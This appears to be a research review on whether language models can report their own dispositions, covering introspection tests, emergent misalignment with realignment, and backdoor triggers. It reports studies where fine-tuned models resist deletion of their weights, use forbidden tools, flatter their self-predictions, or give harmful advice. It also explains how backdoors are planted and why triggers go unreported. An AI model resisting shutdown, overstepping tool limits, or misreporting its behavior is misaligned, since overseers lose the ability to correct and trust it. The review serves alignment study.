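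A drug might make a man bold and also make the word "bold" come to mind when he thinks about himself. He would describe himself correctly, and not by accident, for as long as the drug had both effects. But he would not have checked his description against his conduct, so if the drug stopped affecting his conduct, he would still call himself bold. The combined vectors in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment produce a comparable separation between self-description and behavior in language models. It seems reasonable to say that the gambling model knows its disposition in the modest sense that its answer is true and varies with its training. This does not imply that the answer would stay true if something else altered the model's choices.

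Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think that Comșa and Shanahan's standard for introspection is too weak. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she then says that she has a fever, an internal state has caused an accurate report, but she has not introspected. Song and colleagues require a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also repeated the sampling temperature experiment on four models, including GPT-4.1. The models almost always answered "high" after writing a sentence that was meant to be crazy and "low" after a factual one, whatever their actual temperature. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

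Unlike Gemini's prompt, the gambling model's prompt contains no output from which the model could infer the answer. Its self-report still doesn't meet Song and colleagues' definition, because anyone can test whether the model tends to choose risky options by offering it a lottery, and a one-word choice takes about as much computation as a one-word self-report. The definition is easier to meet when the disposition is complicated. For example, an outsider needs to see many choices to estimate the five numerical weights that Plunkett and colleagues trained into their models, but the model can state all five in one reply, though not very precisely.

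Other researchers see the steering-vector result as a sign of something closer to ordinary introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* infers from it that awareness of a learned tendency comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism, similar to the one that lets some models detect a concept injected into their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests only that the mechanisms may be related. Both tasks involve adding a vector and asking the model about itself, but to detect an injected concept, the model has to report that something unusual is present, whereas it can answer "risk" simply because the vector makes that word more probable.

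*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses two conditions to assess claims of introspection: privileged access and second-order computation (roughly, computation about the model's own states). The common-cause explanation, in which the same internal shift produces both the gambling and the self-report, involves no second-order computation. Steering experiments would better support the introspective explanation if they showed that a later stage of processing represents the shift as a fact about the model, and that blocking this stage stops the self-report but not the gambling.

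The shift may also carry no sign that training caused it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that an outside observer can detect such training by comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier version, but the fine-tuned model has no access to an earlier version when it answers.

### From self-description to behavior

If the same internal shift can cause changes in both a model's choices and its self-descriptions, training the model on self-descriptions might change its choices. Two papers from October 2026 report such effects.

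Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to when the model uses it. They trained each version on one answer: the model's weights, a single running process, a family of models, the model's goal or its preferences. Each version's 1,200 short dialogues stated when the model would remain the same individual and when it would end, but excluded any statement of a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

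They then described a proposal to end one of these five things while leaving the others alone, and asked the model to approve or reject it. On average, the versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. The increases were 52 points for the running process, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In 14 of the 20 other combinations of identity and proposal, the rejection rate fell, so the models had not simply become more resistant to change.

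A further test suggests that the models were applying the definition they had learned. The proposal was to shut down the current deployment and delete its weights. The versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time when an identical deployment would take over, but only 18% of the time when the replacement was an unrelated model. The original models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

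The models chose between labeled options in hypothetical scenarios, and none had an opportunity to protect its weights. Hao and Ho trained each version with only one random seed. A model that has learned "you end when that tensor no longer exists" might simply treat a proposal to delete the tensor as a proposal to kill someone, and respond as characters in its pretraining text would. The researchers did not examine activations, so the results do not show whether a single direction connects the descriptions to the choices.

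Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined models' internals in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each reaction expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable, but at most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word naming the belief. The training resembles that in the gambling experiment, but uses remarks instead of choices.

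The models then chose between replies to situations in a questionnaire written by clinicians. On kinds of question the training had not covered, such as how the model would cope or why an event had happened, they chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. They also chose it more often as a general description of themselves. The training also changed how they answered unrelated factual questions. Models with the "incapable" training answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models with the "capable" training, on questions that both answered correctly when that was not an option.

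Wu and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98 in three models. In contrast, the vectors that Wang and colleagues added for arithmetic functions were dissimilar. Models may have a more definite direction for beliefs about a self than for a function like 3x + 2. But the two groups also measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared the changes that whole adapters produced in the activations, while Wang and colleagues compared the added vectors themselves. Different vectors added at one point in a model could produce similar changes later in it.

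When Wu and colleagues estimated a belief's direction and added it to the untrained model, the largest shifts on the questionnaire were 30% to 60% as large as those from training. They also removed the part of an adapter specific to its belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the model's preference for the trained belief over others of the same kind (positive or negative) from 51.1% to 44.8% (chance is 33.3%). Removing the part specific to another belief of that kind reduced it only to 49.9%. A single direction carries some of what the model learned, but most of the preference remained without it.

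## Self-ratings after misalignment and realignment

A model trained on gambles learns to gamble, so "risk-seeking" describes both its training examples and its later behavior. An accurate self-report could be describing either one. The two differ in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behavior. The examples may be only wrong answers to quiz questions, yet the model afterwards repeats slurs or gives dangerous advice. If it then calls itself harmful, it is describing something its training examples did not contain.

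### Emergent misalignment

Two groups reported the effect in February 2025. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to trivia questions. They gave each model 150 provocative prompts on other subjects, collected ten replies to each and kept the most toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini.

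The other group, Betley and colleagues, named the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of its replies told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise from secure code, or from insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt also mentioned a class.

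The basic finding has held up. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, and for twelve of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good replies. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior. The size of the effect depends on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. *Position* (2026) reports that training on harmless aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned, comparable to the 4.0% another group had found after training on malicious code. Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Some think it strengthens a malicious character the model had learned to imitate in pretraining, while others attribute the effects to the intent the examples imply or to properties of the training process.

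### Two rounds of training

A year after the first demonstrations, Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether models can detect such a change in themselves. They fine-tuned one copy each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another copy of each on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They chose 800 questions because that number had produced the highest toxicity in earlier trials with GPT-4o. They then realigned the trivia copies by training them further on correct answers to the same questions, and the coding copies by training them further on tasks with secure solutions. This gave them three untouched, six misaligned and six realigned models to compare.

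The harmfulness test used 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes, dangerous advice and the like. Each model answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and only the most harmful answer to each prompt counted.

The researchers asked each model whether it was good or evil, honest or dishonest, helpful or unhelpful, harmless or harmful, and aligned or misaligned, and whether people should trust it or fear it. They asked about each of these six pairs in four ways, with 500 prompts per pair for each method. In the first three, the model chose one of the two words, placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, or rated from 1 to 5 how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described it. In the fourth, an indirect method, the researchers gave the model a rule, for example that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, and then asked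 an unrelated question. The language of the reply served as the rating, much as a reply in German did in the Pangolin experiment.

Self-rated misalignment, averaged over the six pairs and four methods, rose from 0.04 in the untouched models to 0.53 in the misaligned ones, then fell to 0.19 after realignment. The table gives the scores for each model in the order untouched, misaligned, realigned. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

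| Model and training data | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07, 0.80, 0.18 | 0.01, 0.69, 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.02, 0.67, 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07, 0.73, 0.60 | 0.09, 0.65, 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07, 0.41, 0.17 | 0.01, 0.51, 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08, 0.56, 0.32 | 0.02, 0.28, 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.09, 0.35, 0.23 |

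The average of 0.53 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that answered at random would score about 0.5. Vaugrante and colleagues varied the order of the options and the direction of the statements, so random answers would average out near the middle. They also scored ambiguous answers in the one-word and language tests as 0.5. Training that only confused a model would therefore raise its self-rating, and they say the code models often produced random or off-task output.

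The trivia results are harder to explain by confusion. The full GPT-4.1 scored 0.89 on the helpful–unhelpful pair, well above chance. In a separate test, the models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in hypothetical situations, such as whether to accept harm as a side effect of reaching a goal. The untouched models almost never chose the misaligned option, while the misaligned trivia models chose it 90% of the time and the misaligned code models chose it 23% of the time.

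The trivia models therefore seem to report a general disposition that goes well beyond their training examples. The examples may still have affected which traits they reported most strongly. On average, the misaligned trivia models rated themselves 0.79 for unhelpful and 0.74 for dishonest, which fairly describe someone who gives wrong answers, but 0.62 for harmful and 0.52 for evil. The models might also have been able to describe the wrong trivia answers they were trained on, but the questions offered only names of traits.

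For code, another test makes the self-descriptions look less accurate. The researchers gave the models a 36-item moral questionnaire and asked them directly which moral values they held. Both measures were scored from −0.5, for the values the original models favored, to 0.5, for the opposite values. After training on insecure code, the average score moved from −0.17 to −0.29 on the questionnaire and from −0.32 to −0.03 on the direct self-descriptions. The models thus described themselves as having moved away from their original values, while their questionnaire answers moved further toward those values. Some of this may be noise, since the researchers consider several items ambiguous and random answers would again produce a score near zero.

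### Where ratings and behavior disagree

Across the fifteen models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness, which compares only the order of the models on each measure, was 0.79. Part of this correlation is due to the three models that were not fine-tuned, which were the least harmful and rated themselves at or near zero. For the twelve fine-tuned models alone, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.66. That is still substantial, though twelve models from one family is a small sample.

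The clearest mismatches between self-rating and measured harmfulness are in the smaller trivia models. Realignment lowered nano's self-rating from 0.65 to 0.14, close to where it had started, but its harmfulness fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. Mini's self-rating also fell a lot, and its harmfulness only a little. Someone who relied on the self-ratings would conclude that realignment had mostly worked on both models. In the code version of mini, by contrast, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32 but the self-rating did not fall.

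These mismatches may be partly an effect of scoring only the worst of ten answers. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

so the model would look harmful on about 65% of prompts, although 90% of its answers were harmless. If it had given harmful answers half the time before realignment, the corresponding figure would have been 99.9%. A fivefold improvement in typical behavior would then appear as a fall of about a third. Nano's low self-rating could be a reasonable description of how it usually answers, and its high harmfulness score a reasonable measure of what it sometimes does. The published scores do not include an average over all ten answers, which would help to settle this.

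*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* measured harmfulness both ways, on Qwen 2.5 32B, and every fine-tuned model looked worse when only the worst of ten answers counted. It also found a mismatch between the models' self-descriptions and their behavior that the scoring does not obviously explain. The researchers trained versions of the model on six kinds of bad data, then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet within ten attempts, the security and legal versions gave a harmful answer to 97% and 92% of prompts, similar to the 87%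 to 93% for the versions that chose the misaligned description. The insecure-code version did so for 65%.

The same split appeared when the researchers showed each version one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial version picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code version picked its very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but it picked its harmless ones 97% of the time.

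One explanation for the accurate reports is that a model trained on bad advice learns to play a malicious character, which would call itself malicious. As in the common-cause account of the gambling model, the model would not need to examine itself. This does not explain why the insecure-code, security and legal versions act maliciously without describing themselves as malicious. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the direction for harmful behavior was nearly at right angles to the one for self-assessment in every version. If this result is confirmed, training could shift one without shifting the other.

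### Whether the ratings reflect the past

Unlike an untouched GPT-4.1, a realigned one has been fine-tuned on the wrong answers and then on the corrections. If a model's self-rating drew on this history, the two might rate themselves differently even if they now behaved alike. In Vaugrante and colleagues' results, all six realigned models rate themselves as more misaligned than the untouched models they came from, but all six are also more harmful. The closest pair is the full GPT-4.1 before this fine-tuning and after trivia realignment, where the self-rating differs by 0.05 and harmfulness by 0.11. A model that had no information about its past and reported only its current disposition could produce all these differences.

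The study contains models with equal harmfulness scores but different histories. Misaligned mini and realigned nano both score 0.60 after trivia training, and they rate themselves 0.67 and 0.14. But they are different sizes, and models with the same worst-of-ten score can differ considerably in their typical behavior. The two code versions of nano avoid the difference in size. Their harmfulness is 0.21 when misaligned and 0.23 when realigned, and their overall self-ratings are 0.35 and 0.23. On the harmless–harmful pair alone, however, the self-rating rises slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, so the direction of the difference depends on which traits are counted. Both models in each comparison had also trained on bad examples, so neither comparison isolates the effect of that training.

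Another difficulty is that the realigned models had more fine-tuning than the untouched ones. Vaugrante and colleagues report no model trained only on the correct answers or only on the secure code. Such training might change how a model rates itself, for instance by making it terse or by disrupting its usual descriptions of itself as a helpful assistant. The good-reply controls in Domingues and colleagues' benchmark show that this kind of training has little effect on harmfulness, but the controls did not measure self-ratings.

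Earlier training leaves traces that a model could in principle draw on when describing itself. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that were trained one way and then in reverse, until their behavioral scores matched the original model's. They still assigned a higher probability to the first round's examples than the original model did. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) finds that classifiers keep internal differences caused by earlier training even after their current training has become the same. Neither result shows that a model's answers about itself depend on such traces.

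Matching two models on behavior is also difficult because a standard test can miss differences between them. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting model looked aligned again on the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, which made the questions resemble the insecure-code training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. If such a model rated itself slightly worse than the original, the rating might reflect this remaining misalignment.

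Apparent effects of earlier training can also come from the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately misaligned and realigned Qwen2.5-14B with risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through another round of risky examples, as if the earlier training had made it resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again.

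One result in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* comes closer to the comparison needed. Some models trained on dialogues in which the assistant claimed to be conscious, and then on bad advice. The earlier training made them rate themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the bad advice alone, while the share of harmful answers hardly changed. However, the dialogues were about the assistant's own nature, so they probably changed how the model talks about itself. That change could last through later training without the model knowing where it came from.

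These questions are about what the model is like now, so they could not show whether it knows its past, even if its behavior perfectly matched an untouched model's. An honest realigned model that had fully recovered and remembered its whole history would call itself harmless, just as an untouched model would. Testing for knowledge of the past requires models that behave alike after different training, and questions about that training.

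## Whether the description is about the model itself or about AI assistants in general

A realigned model that describes itself as harmless may be right only because most AI assistants are harmless. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of how AI assistants behave, and a model that repeated them in the first person would often describe itself correctly. But it would give the same description even if it were an exception and behaved harmfully.

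An accurate self-report is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge until researchers compare it with what someone else could have said about the same model.

### Privileged access

Privileged access is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A hungry woman knows she is hungry without watching herself eat, while other people have to infer it from what she does and says. With language models, the outside observer can be another model, so researchers can compare the two models directly.

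Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran an early test of this kind. They define a model M1 as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

The researchers asked models about properties of their hypothetical replies. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the reply it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked for a property because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just complete the sentence. They did not let the models reason in writing before answering.

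Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of tasks the examples did not cover. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

"Looking Inward" tested for privileged access by fine-tuning one model to predict its own behavior and a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behavior 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior only 31.8% of the time, even though GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. GPT-4o also had an advantage in predicting itself, since Llama predicted GPT-4o's behavior only 36.6% of the time. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

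Another experiment resembles the before-and-after comparisons in the work on trained dispositions. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behavior and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to ordinary prompts, none of which were hypothetical questions. GPT-4o's self-predictions partly followed the resulting change in its behavior, even though nobody had described the change to it. On new prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7% of the time.

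Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and then identifying the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The explanation also suggests that the ability may not extend to dispositions. When asked whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge from the user, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

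*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that self-simulation would count as privileged access but argues that it would not be introspection in a strong sense, because a model can simulate a reply without representing anything about its own states.

### A stranger or a twin

The size of Llama's advantage depends on which model it is compared with. GPT-4o may have done badly because its design and training data are very different from Llama's, and not because Llama has special access to itself. A model more similar to Llama might predict Llama's behavior as well as Llama does.

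Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took this problem into account. They tested 21 open models, including copies of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model itself was more likely to produce,

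ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favored one answer over the other (ΔMeta). If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than that of another model B, even when B is nearly identical to A.

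A model's answers matched the probabilities of a near-twin about as well as its own, and the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities. An experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result. One model's answers matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, and being the same model added nothing further.

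This does not refute *Looking Inward*, whose models also did poorly before fine-tuning. In their later paper on sampling temperature, Song and colleagues describe the *Looking Inward* result as evidence of privileged self-access in larger, fine-tuned models. But the comparison with nearly identical models shows that predicting its own behavior better than an unrelated model does is not enough to show that a model has such access.

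Two papers report a self-advantage without fine-tuning. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models on average estimated the distribution of their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behavior more than a different model's explanation did, in all five families tested. But the other models' explanations came from outside the model's family, so an explanation from a model in the same family might have helped as much.

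In an earlier experiment by another group, models read sentences about right and wrong actions and learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that a simple classifier given only the input text could predict such labels at least as well. With labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The models had probably been classifying the sentences by meaning, even though the task was nominally about their activations.

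### Nine tests of ordinary behavior

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether models can predict their own behavior when nobody has fine-tuned a particular disposition into them. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, exam performance, sycophancy, cheating for points, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each frontier model ran with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total. For each entry, they compared fifteen ways of predicting behavior.

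In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each of 57 academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict, for a given subject, in how many of 100 such situations it would switch to the user's answer. In the control, they asked the same question about a capable AI assistant instead of "you".

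The score for each set of predictions was its correlation with the measured rates across 23 subjects held back for the final test. A model that gives way more often on law than on chemistry should predict a higher rate for law, and it can score well even if all its predictions are too low. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for itself on every subject, so its predictions didn't show where it gives way most. When it saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.20. The average rate of the other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37.

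The table gives the results averaged over models and evaluations.

| What the predictor saw | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
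| The model's measured record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself (average) | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI assistants in general did not. With the exact test items, the difference between the self-predictions and the general ones was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any advantage of asking about the model itself is probably small.

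The 0.35 for other models is partly due to averaging several forecasts, which cancels some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by checking each model's answers against every model's behavior. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behavior of the others.

This comparison also helps with the possible objection that a model asked about AI agents in general may draw on its own tendencies, as someone asked how people react to bad news may consult his own reactions. A good general answer could then contain self-knowledge. In a preliminary analysis, when models predicted another named model's exam scores, their answers fitted their own scores (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar think that a model reading an exam question starts to work it out, whichever model's score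 it is predicting. But the self-advantage on exam performance shrank to 0.03 on the final test data.

A general answer is also hard to beat if all models behave alike. To estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular, the researchers calculated

1 − (r/c)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation would be specific to the model. The share was only about 4% for exam performance, because the models found the same subjects difficult. It was highest, at about 97%, in a test of whether an airline's customer service agent breaks company rules when a customer keeps pushing.

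Another weakness of the airline test is that the model saw only the start of a long conversation, so a bad prediction might reflect the difficulty of forecasting the rest. The test of demographic bias avoids this problem because the model made single decisions, for example about loans or parole. The researchers measured how its answers changed with the applicant's age, race and sex. About 76% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there was plenty for it to know about itself. Yet even when it could see the exact items, its predictions about itself and about AI agents in general both scored 0.26.

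The results do not completely rule out self-knowledge. With the exact items, self-predictions added a little to what the other models' behavior already predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12), mostly in the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items well, which would help in predicting any model.

### Flattering answers and larger models

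Models predicted less misconduct when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, their predictions were 15 percentage points lower when based on a description alone and 9 points lower when based on the exact items. Models also predicted higher exam scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the ones they had planned, but the shift flatters the model in both cases.

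In one evaluation, an agent under increasing pressure can use a forbidden tool to finish its task. Every model said it would never do so, but these self-reports were on average 42 points below the measured rates, so a model's denial is poor evidence that it will behave well. Questions about AI agents in general produced more varied answers, which correlated at 0.26 with the models' behavior. The word "you" seems to prompt a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the general question seems to prompt an estimate of frequency.

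Frontier models' self-reports did not score detectably higher than those of the smaller models. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to have more accurate self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance. Reasoning improved some models' predictions about themselves when they saw the exact items, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

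### Training a model on its own record

If a model lacks knowledge of its own tendencies, developers might try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each had answered "yes" to various kinds of question, then tested whether the models could predict their own tendency to answer "yes" to kinds left out of the training.

Fine-tuning a model to describe itself also changes the model. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its behavior before training, but only 0.85 with its behavior afterwards. Before training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with its behavior, so they did improve, but by less than the 0.95 figure would suggest. Training it again on its new behavior could change that behavior again.

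The training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On demographic bias, Llama-3.3-70B's self-reports improved by 0.22, but predictions of its behavior based only on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.13, because the fine-tuning had made Llama more typical. About 0.09 of the improvement in self-reports might therefore be specific to Llama.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*. It raised Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single replies from 45.8% to 73.6%, but barely improved Llama's reports of how often it does things across situations. The correlation between those reports and its actual behavior was 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. The same happened with three other models. A model can therefore learn to predict its next reply without learning how it generally behaves, so Binder and colleagues' success with single replies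 is weak evidence about whether models know their dispositions.

### How this fits with the fine-tuning results

These results are compatible with the experiments in which a model trained on gambles calls itself risk-seeking, because the two test different kinds of self-description. The gambling experiments give a model one strong, narrow disposition and compare its answers before and after training, or with the answers of a copy trained the opposite way. Blandfort and Pawar ask how often an ordinary model does something in each of many situations, when nobody has deliberately trained it to act differently across them. The word "risk-seeking" describes the gambling model well, but it would take a much more detailed answer to say in which of 23 subjects a model most often gives way to the user.

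A shared picture of AI assistants cannot explain why a risk-seeking copy of a model and a cautious one describe themselves differently, or how a fine-tuned GPT-4o reported random preferences that the original model could not guess. So Blandfort and Pawar's results do not undermine the finding that fine-tuning can produce self-descriptions that depend on the trained disposition. But that finding is no reason to trust a model's account of its ordinary behavior. Unless someone has checked the account against the model's behavior, it is better to assume that it describes AI assistants in general, in somewhat flattering terms.

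The two sets of results may also have a common explanation. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of a single reply is present in the activations that produce it, while how often a model does something across many situations is not represented in any one run. Fine-tuning on gambles may be an exception. Wang and colleagues' adapter pushed the activations in much the same direction even on unrelated text, so the trained disposition may be present in them when someone asks about it. No experiment has yet tested this by comparing a trained disposition with ordinary behavior in the same model.

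Fine-tuning might also change what a model says about other AI systems. If training a model to take risks makes it more likely to answer "risk" when asked about itself, the training may have the same effect when the model is asked about other systems. For the insecure-code result, Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that pretraining text may already have linked unsafe code with reports of writing dangerous code. That link need not be specific to the model giving the answer.

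The replication by Bozoukov and colleagues cannot show whether the tuned models are describing themselves or AI assistants in general. Its sample questions are all about "you", and it reports no answers from the tuned models about AI assistants in general or about another named model. The same doubt applies to the self-ratings that rose with misalignment and fell with realignment, since a misaligned model might have given all assistants worse ratings.

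Researchers could test for this by asking each question about the model and about a typical AI assistant, before and after fine-tuning. If *S* is the model's rating of itself and *G* is its rating of a typical assistant, the part of the change that is specific to the model is

(S after − S before) − (G after − G before).

Suppose that the gambling model's rating of its own appetite for risk rises from 30 to 90, and its rating of a typical assistant's rises from 35 to 50. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives 60 − 15 = 45, so most of the change concerns the model itself. If both ratings rose by 60, the difference would be 0. The model would still be describing itself accurately as "risk-seeking", but the description would be no more about this model than about any other.

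Even a large result would not establish privileged access. Anyone who read the training examples could tell that the model would prefer gambles, and Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes facts that follow from the training data, which is why they distinguish it from out-of-context reasoning. A test of privileged access would need a nearly identical model as the outside observer. Researchers could train a second copy of the original model to predict the gambling model's choices, presented as those of another system, and ask it to describe that system. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes a similar test for its own experiments, in which a different model learns to predict the base model's response.

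This test would work better with the random numerical preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o than with a taste for risk, because both copies would report a taste for risk equally well.

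## Training models to report behaviors and triggers they acquired

The gambling model prefers the risky option in every lottery. Other trained behaviors appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word or date. Researchers call this a backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding training examples in which a harmful reply always follows the trigger, but one can also form by accident. Dubiński and colleagues liken the misalignment that remains in some realigned models to a backdoor learned incidentally from training data.

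Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally on almost every prompt. It would be useful if the model could state the trigger when asked, but triggers are what models report least well without training in self-report.

### Triggers that models cannot name

A model might be able to report that it has a backdoor without knowing what triggers it. Betley and colleagues had some success getting this easier kind of report from models they had trained to take risks only when a trigger was present. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the result on Gemma 3 12B. Their models learned the behavior with either adapters or a steering vector, but did not report it accurately.

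The steering vector may explain this. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, and the model still gambled only when the trigger was present. They think the vector works through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The vector may make the last token draw more heavily on the trigger, whose contribution happens to push the model toward risk. When they restored the original model's attention queries (the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token draws on) at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working, which is preliminary evidence for this explanation. If they are right, the vector does not push the model toward risk when a question lacks the trigger. On the common-cause account, nothing would then make the model more likely to report risk-taking.

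Stating the trigger itself is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) describes earlier findings that even advanced models fail at this by default, and attributes the failure to the "reversal curse". A model that has learned that A leads to B often cannot work back from B to A. In the training data, the trigger comes before the harmful reply, but a model asked about the trigger must start from the harmful behavior and name its cause. Fine-tuning also usually trains a model to produce only the replies, so it learns to react to the trigger in the prompt but gets no practice in writing it.

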